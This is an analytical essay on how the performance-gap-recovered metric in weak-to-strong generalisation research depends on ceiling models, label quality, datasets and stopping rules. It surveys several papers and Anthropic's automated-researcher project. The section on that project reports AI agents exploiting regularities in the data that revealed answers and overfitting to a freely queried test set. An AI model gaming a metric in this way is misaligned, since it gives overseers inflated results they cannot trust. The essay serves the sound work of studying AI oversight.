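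The choice of training method can matter more than an extra step. A linear probe leaves the model unchanged and trains only a simple classifier on its internal activations. On a subset of the language tasks, probes trained on correct labels averaged 72%, while full fine-tuning on correct labels averaged 82%. If the floor were 60%, a student scoring 70% would have a PGR of 0.83 against the probe and 0.45 against the fine-tuned model. A probe clearly doesn't capture the model's full capabilities, but the ten-point difference came entirely from how the researchers used the labels. Two epochs of fine-tuning are probably not the best use of them either.

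Burns and colleagues also fine-tuned a model on weak labels and then trained a probe on correct ones. The probe averaged 78%. Fine-tuning on weak labels had evidently made the right answers easier for a simple classifier to find, an effect that can't be seen in the weakly supervised student's final score.

Prompting gives the best support for the paper's description. On seven language tasks, models were given five correctly labelled examples in the prompt, without fine-tuning. Small models did badly, but for the largest ones, prompting was competitive with fine-tuning on correct labels on many tasks. Similar scores from two such different methods make it less likely that either leaves much of a model's ability unused, though both could miss the same abilities. The result also makes a high PGR on these tasks less impressive, because if five examples bring out most of GPT-4's ability, the weak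 supervisor does not have to contribute much.

For smaller models, training on all the correct labels may not be the best way to use them. The team varied the difficulty of the correctly labelled training examples while keeping their number fixed. Accuracy rose at first as the team included harder examples, but for smaller models it then fell, generally once the examples were too hard for the model to fit. A ceiling model trains on all the examples, so leaving out the hardest ones might have raised some ceilings. On some datasets, accuracy also dropped as the ceiling models got larger. More plausibly, this happened because fine-tuning brought out less of the larger models' knowledge of the task, although the paper's description, taken literally, would mean that they had less knowledge.

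In chess, students with much weaker supervisors sometimes scored below a model of the same size that had not been fine-tuned. The pretraining data contained many games by fairly strong players, so the models could already solve some puzzles. PGR cannot show this loss, because it measures improvement from the supervisor's score. If the supervisor scores 30%, the student 40% and the ceiling 80%, the PGR is 0.20. But if the student would have scored 45% without fine-tuning, the weak labels have lowered its score by five points, and a PGR measured from 45% would be −0.14.

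Correct labels did not always help in chess either. Fine-tuning on correct solutions to easy puzzles raised the models' average scores, but on the hardest puzzles the fine-tuned models did about as well as models without fine-tuning, or slightly worse. A ceiling therefore depends both on which examples are labeled and on whether the labels are correct.

The ceiling set by training on correct labels also depends on pretraining. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) analyses a simplified mathematical setting in which the strong model starts from random values instead of pretrained ones. On a hard enough problem, that model learns almost nothing from correct labels and performs worse than the weak supervisor. Real experiments avoid this extreme case by starting from pretrained models, but the proof shows that correct labels alone do not guarantee a good upper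 bound.

### The ceiling in the released code

Other researchers can build on the code that Burns and colleagues released, but it is a re-implementation, and they warn users that its settings differ from those in the paper. A comment in the code describes the learning rates, which control how much the model changes at each training step, as "not particularly tuned". If a learning rate suits noisy labels better than correct ones, the ceiling will be too low.

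The code splits the training data in half. The ceiling model trains on the correct labels for one half, and the student trains on the weak labels for the other, so both have the same number of training examples. This is the right choice for measuring how much bad labels reduce performance. To measure the most that the model could achieve, an experimenter would train the ceiling on both halves, since correct labels are available for both.

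The code also excludes a pair of models from the PGR calculation when the weak model scores at least as high as the ceiling. This is sensible, but these pairs would alert a reader to a failed ceiling run, so a paper that excludes them should report how many there were.

### Reward modelling and the 70% ceiling

The reward-modelling ceilings look very low, since even the best models trained on human comparisons predicted only about 70% of the test comparisons. Disagreement between people probably explains part of the shortfall. But random errors in the test labels don't change PGR on average, so they can't explain why students recovered only 10% of the gap.

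A performance gap recovered (PGR) of 1 means different things in different tasks. A chess puzzle has a best first move, so a student with a PGR of 1 is as good at finding best moves as a copy of the same model trained on the solutions. In reward modelling, a student with a PGR of 1 is as good at predicting the choices of OpenAI's labellers, biases included, as a model trained on those choices.

The "correct" labels in this setting are human feedback, even though the experiment is meant to study a future in which human feedback is too weak. The ceiling is therefore the kind of reward model that developers already train. A PGR of 10% means that a small model's labels were a poor substitute for human labels. It doesn't measure how much more the strong model could learn from labels better than those people provide.

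Drawing on all three settings, Burns and colleagues wrote in 2023 that ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback "will likely scale poorly" to superhuman models. The 2024 version changed "will likely" to "may". The softer wording is easier to defend because the reward-modelling result, the least encouraging of the three, compares a small model with people but does not compare people with anything better.

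The gap between floor and ceiling was also narrow. Reward-modelling accuracies in the paper's graphs run from about 60% to 72%. If the floor is 62% and the ceiling 70%, a PGR of 10% is a gain of 0.8 points. With 2,000 test comparisons, the standard error of a 70% score is about one point, so a single PGR of 10% would be weak evidence of a real improvement. The result is convincing mainly because it recurred across many pairs of models.

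In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) used the same three-model design on public preference data. Their results show how much a reward-modelling ceiling depends on whose preferences it uses. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on correct labels from several datasets and used a 1-billion-parameter Llama as the weak supervisor. The table gives accuracy on one test, Anthropic's comparisons of helpful responses.

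| Model | Correct labels used in training | Accuracy on Anthropic's test |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | Anthropic's comparisons | 72.6% |
| 8 billion parameters | UltraFeedback | 64.7% |
| 8 billion parameters | HelpSteer3 | 61.0% |
| 1 billion parameters | Anthropic's comparisons | 69.5% |

All three datasets are about helpfulness. The large model trained on HelpSteer3 scored 79.3% on HelpSteer3's own test, but on Anthropic's test it scored more than eight points below a model an eighth of its size. The datasets have different prompts, response styles and labelling rules, so a score of 72.6% reflects familiarity with Anthropic's data more than a general ability to judge helpfulness.

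When a student trains on one dataset and is tested on another, its gap to the ceiling depends on which dataset the ceiling model was trained on. Averaged over such cases, ordinary weak-to-strong students scored 6.37 points below a strong model trained on correct labels from the test's own dataset. A strong model trained on correct labels from the student's dataset scored 5.22 points below that same model, so only the remaining 1.15 points came from the weak labels. An experimenter who used the first model as the ceiling and attributed the whole gap to weak supervision would overstate its effect more than fivefold.

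Le and colleagues also found extreme PGR values when the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling was narrow. With Qwen models, one method had a PGR of 1,537.5%, meaning that the student's gain over its supervisor was about 15 times the gap. Another had −1,315.4%, a loss of about 13 times the gap. They also report gains in percentage points, which are much easier to interpret in such cases.

### Using the correct labels to decide when to stop

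A strong student can overfit to its supervisor's mistakes within a single epoch, without seeing any example twice. In reward modelling, when the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy often rose at first and then fell well before the epoch ended. Burns and colleagues point out that the training objective makes this expected, because with unlimited data a student that simply fits the weak labels would imitate the supervisor perfectly and have a PGR of zero. A good PGR from ordinary training therefore depends partly on stopping before the student learns to reproduce too many of the supervisor's mistakes.

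To find out how much stopping training at a better time could help, the team measured accuracy against the correct labels throughout training and took the best point. They call this "cheating" and say it is not a valid method, since a real supervisor would not have the labels. It raised PGR by about 5 percentage points in reward modelling. On the language tasks, it raised PGR by 15 points over the end of training and by 10 points over stopping according to the weak labels.

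Stopping by the correct labels is an oracle that picks the best saved version of one model. It sets a limit on what any stopping rule could achieve on that training run, at least among the points measured, but not on methods that change the training itself. The confidence loss is one such method, and it also made the choice of stopping point matter less. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, stopping by the correct labels instead of the weak ones added about 15 points of PGR with ordinary training but only about 5 with the confidence loss.

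The team notes that its best accuracies may be slightly too high because the measurements are noisy, so the oracle's benefit is probably a little smaller than these figures. The ceiling and the student also need to be scored the same way, either both at the end of training or both at their peaks. Suppose the floor is 60%, the student finishes at 65% after peaking at 67%, and the ceiling finishes at 80% after peaking at 82%. Comparing final scores gives a PGR of 0.25, and comparing peaks gives 0.32. Comparing the student's peak with the ceiling's final score gives 0.35, which unfairly favors the student because only the student is scored at its peak.

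In reward modelling, combining this stopping rule with generative fine-tuning produced a PGR of roughly 30–40%, which Burns and colleagues describe as competitive with their results in the other two settings. This PGR is a useful estimate of what better methods might achieve, but obtaining it requires the correct labels, so it is not comparable with results from methods that work without them.

The team also used correct labels to develop the methods, so they held back GPT-4 and tuned the methods only on smaller models and eight of the language datasets. This makes the GPT-4 results a more trustworthy test of the methods. It also means that the team did not tune the methods' settings for GPT-4. Someone who wanted the highest possible ceiling would want to tune the ceiling's training for the model being tested.

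### Leaked knowledge and mistakes that are hard to copy

Burns and colleagues worry about two ways their experiments may be easier than supervising a superhuman model. One is pretraining leakage. The models had read enormous amounts of text written by people, which very likely included science questions much like those in one of the test datasets, so a weak supervisor may only have to bring out what the student had already learned from human writing. A superhuman model's most important knowledge might appear nowhere in its training text, and could be harder to bring out.

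"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" includes an experiment in which AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, labelled photographs for two newer models. Those models had learned from images without any labels, so no correct classifications could have leaked into them. The students and the ceilings were both linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal features. The students were trained on AlexNet's labels and the ceilings on the correct ones.

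| Strong model | AlexNet | Student | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 56.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% | 57.8% |
| ViT-B/8 | 56.6% | 64.2% | 74.9% | 41.5% |

Students clearly beat their supervisor without leakage, which is good evidence that leakage doesn't fully explain weak-to-strong generalisation. But one experiment on image classification can't show how much leakage contributed to the language results. The table also shows that comparing PGR across models can mislead. The ViT student gained 7.6 points and the ResNet student 4.1, but the ViT student has the lower PGR because its ceiling is much higher.

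The other worry concerns the supervisor's errors. Large students were surprisingly bad at copying a small model's mistakes, and larger students copied fewer of them, but a future model trained on human text may be extremely good at predicting human mistakes. To imitate that situation, the team made copying trivial by adding a sentence to every question stating whether the supervisor thought the answer was correct. Average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002 with ordinary training, and from around 0.8 to 0.046 with the confidence loss.

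The team also made artificial weak labels that matched a real supervisor's error rate but contained different kinds of mistakes. When the errors were random, students could learn to ignore them and become much more accurate than their labels. In a separate test with linear probes, where the student could copy the supervisor exactly, it barely improved on the supervisor. The nearly 80% recovered on the language tasks therefore depends on the particular mistakes that small language models make. Human supervisors may make mistakes that a strong model learns much more easily.

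## Methods that match or beat the correct-label ceiling

EleutherAI repeated the weak-to-strong experiments with a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model as the supervisor and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model as the student. The student beat its supervisor on all 21 datasets where it had room to do so. EleutherAI then tried to improve on these results by having a student relabel its own training data and training a fresh copy on the new labels, changing the training objective, and using simple classifiers on the student's activations to drop or replace labels that looked wrong. None of these methods helped consistently, and EleutherAI inferred that ordinary weak-to-strong training might already bring out nearly all of the strong model's knowledge of these tasks.

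Failed improvements are weak evidence for that. Most of the attempts relied more heavily on what the student already found natural, so they may share a weakness that a different method would avoid. A PGR below 1 also counts against the inference, because it means the same network scored higher when trained on correct labels. Either the network learned something new from those labels, or training on the weak labels left some of its knowledge unused. The confidence loss was the most promising change. It beat the ordinary objective on 16 of the 21 datasets, but EleutherAI's statistical tests could not rule out chance (p = 0.135 and 0.079). Burns and colleagues had found this loss most useful for much larger students, and EleutherAI acknowledges that its negative results may not apply to such students.

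EleutherAI's PGRs also measure something slightly different from the original ones, because the group scored models by the area under the ROC curve (AUC). AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random true item above a random false one, so it doesn't depend on the model's threshold between "yes" and "no". A student that ranks items well but answers "yes" too often loses accuracy but not AUC, so its PGR can depend on which measure is used.

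### Adding the supervisor's knowledge to the ceiling

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used EleutherAI's code and concluded that students had more left to gain than the correct-label ceiling suggests. They paired four supervisors of roughly one to three billion parameters with three students of seven to nine billion, and tested each pair on 15 datasets. With only a new classifier on top, the students averaged 75.1%. The supervisors scored 4.1 points more than that, the students after weak-to-strong training 7.4 points more, and the ceiling models 11.2 points more. The PGR of the average scores is therefore

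$$\frac{7.4 - 4.1}{11.2 - 4.1} \approx 0.46.$$

Goel and colleagues argue that this ceiling is too low, because the supervisor has knowledge that the strong model lacks. They propose a second ceiling, which counts an item as solved if either the supervisor or the model trained on correct labels gets it right. This ceiling is 14.1 points above the starting score, and measured against it, the same students have a PGR of 3.3/10.0, or 0.33.

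To find out where the students' gains came from, the team divided the test items into four groups by whether the supervisor and the correct-label model each answered correctly. The shares in the table follow from the average scores.

| Supervisor | Correct-label model | Share of test items | Trained student's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 76.3% | 97% |
| Wrong | Right | 10.0% | 71.9% |
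| Right | Wrong | 2.9% | 42.2% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10.8% | 12% |

The second row shows students answering correctly where their supervisors were wrong, which is what Burns and colleagues mean by eliciting a strong model's knowledge. The third row is the evidence for the new ceiling. Students answered 42.2% of these items correctly, although the same network trained on correct labels had missed them all. Goel and colleagues conclude that the supervisors passed on knowledge of their own. They also found that students gained more on tasks where their mistakes differed from their supervisors', and this pattern weakened but remained after they adjusted for differences in accuracy.

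Some of the 42.2% may be chance. When the team fine-tuned on the other half of the correctly labelled data, about 10% of predictions changed. The team compares the third row with the fourth, where students got only 12% right, and attributes most of the difference to the supervisor's knowledge. But items that both models missed are probably harder than items that a small model could answer, so a strong model would be less likely to get them right on a second attempt anyway. A better comparison would be a second correct-label model, trained on the other half of the data. If it also got about 40% of the third-row items right, the students' success there could be explained without the supervisor's knowledge.

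Reaching the combined ceiling of 89.2% requires knowing which model to trust on every disputed item, and only the answer key provides that. The supervisor and the correct-label model disagree on 12.9% of items. The correct-label model is right on 10.0 of those 12.9 points, and the supervisor is right on the other 2.9. Always trusting the correct-label model gives 86.3%. Suppose a practical rule sides with the supervisor on half of the items where only the supervisor is right, but also on a tenth of the items where only the correct-label model is right. The rule gains 1.45 points and loses 1.0, for a total of about 86.8%.

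A combined ceiling can also rise when the second set of predictions adds no knowledge. The questions are yes-or-no, so a coin flip would correctly answer about half of the 13.7% that the correct-label model misses. Combining the two gives a ceiling of about 93%, higher than the 89.2% with the supervisor. A second copy of the model would have a similar effect. If its predictions differ from the first copy's on 10% of questions and both are equally accurate, half of the differences are corrections, and the combined ceiling is about 91%. The 2.9 points gained by adding the supervisor therefore don't show by themselves that it has separate knowledge. The 89.2% is also not an upper limit on the task, because a better method might solve some of the items that both models missed.

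The 7.4-point gain is an average over only the supervisors that were already good enough to help. The team removed three weaker supervisors from the analysis after finding that some students lost accuracy when trained on those supervisors' labels.

### Students that score above the ceiling

If a PGR exceeds 100% by more than measurement error can explain, the ceiling was not the maximum attainable performance. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (Shi, Cheng et al., 2025) reports PGRs of 120.5%, 121.3% and 126.8% on mathematics problems.

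Their method gives the student cleaner labels without removing all the hard questions. The supervisor answers each question ten times, and the team keeps a question only if the most common answer appears often enough. This makes the labels more accurate but leaves an easier and less varied training set. In one case, counting and probability problems fell from 10.8% of the set to 4.3%. The team therefore trains a first student on the kept questions and has it answer the discarded ones. The team then adds the student's most consistent answers to the training set and trains the original strong model on the combined set.

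On GSM8K, a test of school-level word problems, the supervisor scored 74.8% and the ceiling was 80.4%, as inferred from the reported PGRs. A 70-billion-parameter Llama student scored 81.5%, beating the ceiling by 1.1 points, or about 15 of the 1,319 questions. On a harder test of 500 problems, a DeepSeek student scored 21.8% against an inferred ceiling of 19.6%, a lead of 11 questions. Both student scores are the best from several filtering thresholds, which favours the students. The results are good evidence that the method nearly matches the ceiling, but weaker evidence that it beats it.

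The reference solutions may also have set out their reasoning less well than the supervisors' solutions, which would explain a low ceiling. The supervisors were chat models already trained to give good answers, and the students learned from their full written solutions. If the students picked up a better way of setting out their reasoning, the "weak" labels contained useful information that the correct ones lacked. Shi and colleagues describe a high PGR as a sign that training has extracted the strong model's full potential, but a PGR of 120% means that the student outperformed the ceiling model, so the ceiling model had not reached that potential.

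### Dividing by a fraction of a point

The extreme PGRs in Le and colleagues' experiments on preference data have a simpler cause, which is the small gap in raw accuracy between the supervisor and the ceiling. These PGRs come from in-distribution tests, where a reward model is trained and tested on comparisons from the same dataset. In SEAM, the strong model writes reasons based on stated principles, and the weak model uses them to choose the label.

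| Dataset | Method | Supervisor | Ceiling | Student | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Confidence loss | 87.97% | 88.05% | 89.20% | 1,537.5% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | SEAM | 87.97% | 88.05% | 91.33% | 4,200% |
| Anthropic Helpful | SEAM | 71.05% | 71.31% | 67.63% | −1,315.4% |

PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset about safe responses, has 1,222 test comparisons, so the gap of 0.08 points amounts to about one comparison. On Anthropic's comparisons of helpful responses, the gap of 0.26 points amounts to about six out of 2,332. SEAM raised one reward model's score by 3.4 points and lowered the other's by 3.4, but a reader who saw only the percentages might think it had greatly improved one model and ruined the other.

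The team trained each model three times, and the PKU-SafeRLHF ceiling had a standard deviation of 0.42 points. Raising the ceiling by that amount would cut the confidence loss's PGR from 1,537.5% to 246%. Lowering it by as much would put the ceiling below the supervisor and make the PGR −362%, even though the student's accuracy would still be 89.20%. A PGR like this should be reported with a confidence interval, but here the interval would be too wide to be useful.

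When the ceiling falls below the floor, better students get lower PGRs. Suppose the supervisor scores 70% and the ceiling model 69%. A student at 72% beats both and has a PGR of −2, while a student at 68% does worse than both and has a PGR of +2. A negative PGR usually means that the student did worse than its supervisor, but it can also come from a good student and a failed ceiling. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* has examples of the usual case. It trained students from 154 checkpoints saved throughout a Pythia model's pre-training, and students from roughly the first 15 failed to beat a much smaller supervisor.

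Such cases were common in Le and colleagues' results. They tested ordinary weak-to-strong training on six datasets with two model families. PGR was above 100% in five of the 12 combinations and below zero in three. Only the other four fell in the range where PGR can be read as the share of a gap. Most of the out-of-range results came from the Qwen family, where the supervisor and the ceiling were less than one point apart on four of the six datasets.

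### A ceiling from the dataset used for testing

When Le and colleagues trained students on one dataset and tested them on another, they used a strong model trained on correct labels from the test's own dataset as the ceiling. Let *S* be the student's training dataset, *T* the test dataset, and *A* accuracy on the test. The distance from student to ceiling has two parts:

$$A(\text{ceiling}_T) - A(\text{student}_S) = \underbrace{A(\text{ceiling}_T) - A(\text{ceiling}_S)}_{\text{loss from transfer}} + \underbrace{A(\text{ceiling}_S) - A(\text{student}_S)}_{\text{loss from weak labels}}.$$

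For a Llama student trained on HelpSteer3 and tested on Anthropic's helpful responses, the distance was 18.2 points. Of these, 11.7 points arose because even a model trained on correct HelpSteer3 labels did badly on this test, and the other 6.6 came from the weak labels. The average loss from weak labels was much smaller, at 1.15 points, and Le and colleagues' method reduced it to 0.23 by keeping the student's internal activations close to those of the original model.

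This split is clearly better than a single gap, but it assumes that the best training data for a test comes from the test's own dataset, which was false for PKU-SafeRLHF. The Llama ceiling trained on PKU-SafeRLHF scored 89.3% on its test. The same model scored 96.5% after training on correct labels from RAIL, a smaller dataset about responsible behaviour. Even the 1-billion-parameter supervisor scored 93.6% after training on RAIL, more than four points above the 8-billion-parameter ceiling. The larger model's "loss" from transfer was therefore −7.2 points, which is a gain.

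The Qwen models behaved the same way, which changes how to interpret the student's PGR of 1,537.5%. The Qwen model trained on RAIL scored 95.3% on the PKU-SafeRLHF test, compared with 88.05% for the official ceiling. With 95.3% as the ceiling, the same student's PGR is 17%, because it gained 1.2 points out of at least seven possible.

It is unclear why the RAIL models did so much better. The team used the same learning rate and number of training passes for its models, and those settings may have been a poor fit for PKU-SafeRLHF. Models trained on the RAIL comparisons may also have learned a simpler rule that happens to match PKU-SafeRLHF's test labels. If so, 95.3% would still be a valid lower bound on the highest attainable score on this test, but it would be weaker evidence of how well the model judges safety.

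### Training without any labels

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* removes the weak supervisor altogether. Its method, internal coherence maximisation (ICM), has a pretrained model label the training questions itself, then fine-tunes the model on those labels. ICM looks for a set of labels that fit together, using the score

$$U = \alpha P - I.$$

*P* measures how well the model can predict each label from the others. It is high when the labels seem to follow a single idea, such as whether a solution is mathematically correct. *I* counts contradictions, such as two different answers to the same problem both labelled true, and α sets the balance between the two. Without the *I* term, a model could get a high score by giving every item the same label. Trying every set of labels would take too long, so ICM starts with about eight random labels, adds or revises one at a time, and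 usually keeps a change only if it raises the score.

The table compares accuracy after fine-tuning Llama models on four sources of labels. The first two tasks are checking solutions to GSM8K problems and spotting false claims in TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. In Alpaca, the model picks which of two responses is more helpful and harmless. In the last task, it picks which of two blog posts a man wrote.

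| Task | Correct labels | Crowdworkers' labels | GPT-4o's labels | ICM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 78.1% | – | 75.1% | 77.0% |
| TruthfulQA | 92.0% | – | 81.9% | 90.9% |
| Alpaca | – | 65.5% | 65.2% | 68.0% |
| Author's gender | 80.5% | – | 77.0% | 79.7% |

On tasks where correct labels exist, ICM scores within about a point of the correct-label ceiling. The gap was so small that the researchers suspected the labels had leaked. They repeated the experiment with the labels removed from the file, and one of them separately reproduced the findings with different code and a different model.

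The comparison with crowdworkers is harder to interpret because each Alpaca training label came from one person, while each test label was the majority vote of four. A model trained on single votes learns from random mistakes that a majority vote would have removed. ICM's 2.5-point lead shows that it can beat this kind of human supervision. A model trained on majority votes might have set a higher ceiling, but the paper does not report results for one.

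The GSM8K ceiling also depends on a language model. A solution can reach the right answer by faulty steps, so Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared the steps with a reference solution. If Claude made mistakes that the Llama model would also make, ICM's labels could agree with the "correct" ones because both contained the same errors. The gender task avoids this problem because the bloggers reported their own gender. Five human annotators scored about 60% on it, so a ceiling based on human accuracy would have been 20 points below what the model could do.

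### Why correct labels may not be the best labels

Training on ICM's labels works well even though they contain mistakes. To test whether this is because the tasks tolerate errors, the team added random errors to the correct labels until they were only as accurate as ICM's. Llama models given these labels as examples in a prompt did substantially worse than models given ICM's. The team suspects that ICM's labels are more useful because they fit the model's own understanding of the task.

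*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a theoretical account along these lines. A large model can fit a limited set of labels in many ways, some of which depend on accidents of the training examples, so a model that fits correct labels exactly can still do poorly on new questions. The paper argues that favouring answers that the pretrained model finds jointly likely acts as regularisation, a preference for simpler explanations over ones that fit every example. On this view, the model trained on correct labels overfits in a way that a label-free method partly avoids, and adding the same regularisation to its training might raise the ceiling. This control would be worth running because an overfitted ceiling is easier to match.

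The ICM paper also tests the method on a commercial assistant. The pretrained version of Claude 4 Sonnet labeled 5,000 pairs of responses, and the researchers used those labels to train a reward model, which they then used to train an assistant. They trained a second assistant with a reward model based on the human labels that Anthropic uses in production. The two assistants scored about the same on average. The one trained without human labels did better on chat and safety but worse on mathematics and coding, where the researchers suspect the human labels were better. The scores came from Claude 4 Opus's own reward model, so this comparison has the same weakness as every gold-model experiment.

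Label-free training can't teach a model a preference that nothing in the task reveals. The team demonstrated this by pretending to prefer any poem that mentioned the sun and asking the model only which of two poems was better. ICM did no better than guessing. Correct labels help more when people want something that the model wouldn't think of by itself.

### Training on easy questions

If people can't label hard questions reliably, they can still label easy ones and hope that a model trained on them will apply what it learns to the hard ones. Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested this in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024), using questions that ranged from primary-school science to university level. Models trained on easy questions often did about as well on hard ones as the ceiling models, which were trained on hard questions.

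They also pointed out that hard questions cost more to label and that their labels tend to contain more errors. These errors lower the ceiling. Suppose an untrained model scores 50% on hard questions and one trained on easy questions scores 68%. If a model trained on noisy hard labels scores 69%, easy training appears to recover 95% of the gap. If clean hard labels would have produced 75%, it recovers only 72%. The noisy ceiling is the right comparison for someone deciding which labels to buy, because the hard labels they would get are noisy, but measuring how much ability easy training leaves unused requires the clean ceiling.

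The ceiling also depends on which questions count as hard. Hase and colleagues mostly used human measures, such as school grade. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) instead estimates difficulty from which questions models get right, and trains on one band of difficulty at a time. It warns that these estimates could change as models improve. The same dataset can therefore give different "hard" training sets and ceilings.

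### Tests built to make these methods fail

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) argue in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* that earlier tests made both label-free and easy-to-hard training look too good. In the usual datasets, truth is the most noticeable difference between items, about half of the training items are true, and every question has an answer. They built datasets that each lack one of these features. None of the methods they tried, including combinations of the two approaches, performed reliably on these datasets.

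Some of the new datasets contain a distraction that is more noticeable than the truth. In one, each mathematics problem comes with a correct and an incorrect solution, and a character in the prompt agrees with one of them at random. In another, the model judges whether politicians' statements are factually correct, but the statements also differ in political leaning. Most methods picked up the political leaning even when the prompt asked about facts. As in the poem about the sun, but in a more realistic setting, the labels are consistent with each other but based on the wrong idea.

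Other datasets have unbalanced training sets. The team asked models to detect malicious computer commands after training on sets in which 50%, 99% or 100% of the examples were safe. Real monitoring data would look more like the 99% and 100% sets, because attacks are rare. The final dataset mixes mathematics with political opinions, and a good method should be confident about the mathematics and uncertain about the opinions.

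Canavan and colleagues compare these methods with two ceilings: a prompt containing correctly labelled examples, and a simple classifier trained on correct labels. The ceilings help show whether a method scores poorly because the task is hard or because the supervision failed. On the mixed dataset, the prompt also labels political opinions "indeterminate", which reveals which questions have no correct answer. The gap between a method and that ceiling therefore combines the effect of missing labels with the effect of not knowing which questions are answerable.

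The label-free methods also get a little help from the correct labels. A classifier trained without labels may separate true statements from false ones without showing which group is which, so Canavan and colleagues call whichever group gives the higher score "true". This choice uses only one bit of information from the labels, but it guarantees a score no worse than chance, even when a developer without labels might have swapped the two groups.

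## Automated researchers scored on the share of the gap closed

In the experiments so far, people developed a method and then measured how close it came to a ceiling. Anthropic ran two projects in 2026 in which AI agents developed the methods and tried to raise the share of the gap closed. Flaws in a ceiling matter more here because agents can try hundreds of methods and keep the one that scores best, whatever the reason.

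### Nine agents and a PGR of 0.97

The first project, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, gave agents the weak-to-strong problem. The weak supervisor was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat and the strong student was Qwen3-4B-Base. The student had to decide which of two chat responses was better. Its training pairs came from HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, two collections of human preferences. The test set combined other HelpSteer pairs with pairs from RM-Bench and RewardBench 2.

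Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best PGR was 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days. They proposed ideas, trained models, posted their findings on a shared forum, and sent predictions to a server that returned a PGR. After a combined 800 hours and about $18,000 in computing and model costs, their best PGR was 0.97. Each copy had started with a different, deliberately vague suggestion, such as reweighting the training data. Anthropic reports that copies without these suggestions soon settled on similar ideas and reached a PGR a little under three times the researchers' 0.23.

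### What the 0.97 refers to

A PGR of 1 in this experiment means matching the performance of the same Qwen student trained on the correct HelpSteer labels. The floor comes from one small model and the ceiling from one training run or recipe for another, so the PGR of 0.97 doesn't apply to a different pair of models. The experiment used these two models partly because the wide gap between them keeps the ratio stable, and partly because each training run took less than two hours.

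The choice of data matters as much. Part of the test came from RM-Bench and RewardBench 2, but the ceiling model was trained on HelpSteer. In Le and colleagues' experiments, a model trained on correct HelpSteer3 labels did far worse on Anthropic's comparisons than one trained on Anthropic's labels. If something similar happened here, the ceiling was low on RM-Bench and RewardBench 2, and matching it there was easier than the 0.97 score suggests.

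The agents also spent 800 hours improving the student's training, and some of their methods would probably help a model trained on correct labels too. One method, with a PGR of 0.93, trained 16 copies of the student, showed each copy every pair of responses in both orders, and combined the predictions. Suppose the floor is 60%, the ceiling 70% and the student 69.7%, which gives a PGR of 0.97. If the same method raised the ceiling to 73%, the student's PGR would fall to 0.75. Burns and colleagues made this kind of adjustment by giving the ceiling model the same generative fine-tuning as the student.

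### Choosing methods by their test scores

The agents could request a score from the server as often as they liked. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this turned the test set into a validation set, which is data used to choose between methods. A test set gives a fair estimate only if it plays no part in that choice. Otherwise, the winning method's score is partly due to luck.

This effect is larger when the gap is smaller. If the floor and ceiling are ten points apart and each accuracy score has a standard error of one point, each PGR has a standard error of 0.1, even if the floor and ceiling are known exactly. If an agent scores 100 equally good methods with independent errors, the highest PGR will be about 0.25 too high on average. With a gap of 20 points, the same errors would inflate it by about 0.13. Real methods differ in quality, which usually makes the effect smaller, but it can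 be larger if the agent builds each new method on the last one that scored well by luck.

The team found that limiting the number of scores helped only when the limit was extremely strict, at around ten scores in hundreds of hours of work. Under looser limits, the agents rationed their requests and the same problems returned.

Agents could also raise the PGR on the mathematics and coding tasks without using either the weak labels or the strong student's knowledge. They found regularities in the data that revealed many of the answers. The harder questions set aside to test generalisation had the same regularities, so that test didn't expose the problem. Anthropic detected and disqualified the entries that relied on them. The team used the chat data for the main search because it was more resistant to such shortcuts, and kept mathematics and coding for checking the finished methods.

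### Mathematics, code and Claude Sonnet 4

For that check, the team took two methods from the chat experiment and applied them to judging mathematical solutions and computer programs. They could retune the methods' settings but not otherwise change them. The best method had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, where it still did about twice as well as the best human-tuned method. The second method had a PGR of 0.75 on mathematics but made performance on code worse. It relied on the strong model's untrained judgements, which were much less accurate on code.

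The score of 0.94 is good evidence that the agents' result on the chat data was not just luck. But it comes from the same two Qwen models, and the drop to 0.47 shows that even with the models fixed, the share of the gap recovered depends heavily on the task.

A harder test was to use one of the methods on Claude Sonnet 4, with the systems that Anthropic uses to train its commercial models. The method works in stages:

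1. Ask the untrained strong model which response it prefers, with several wordings of the question and both orders of the responses.
2. Estimate how likely each weak label is to be wrong, using signs such as the supervisor's confidence and whether the strong model agrees.
3. Combine the two sources into a probability that each response is the better one, and train the student on these probabilities.
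4. Use the student's predictions to improve the estimates, then train again.

On a chat helpfulness dataset, the best version improved the score by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Wen and colleagues found that the untrained model's preferences were too weak to correct many labels. They suspect their method of asking for those preferences was too simple, because it required an immediate choice of A or B. Letting the model reason first might have worked better.

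The result is in points, so it can't be compared directly with the PGR of 0.97. A gain of 0.5 points would be a PGR of 0.25 if the gap were two points and 0.05 if it were ten. Anthropic's announcement says the team tested the agents' most effective method, but the technical post identifies the tested method as one that had scored 0.78 on the chat data. The trial shows that a method with a high PGR on small models can fail to help a production model, but not whether the 0.97 method would have failed too.

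### How the press described the result

Some reports turned the 0.97 into a broader claim. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* called it a "near-perfect score" and explained a PGR of 1 as the student reaching "its full capability". Anthropic's own announcement had described a PGR of 1 in similar terms, which encouraged that reading. But the article also featured the failed transfer prominently, including in its headline, and mentioned how small the Qwen models were.

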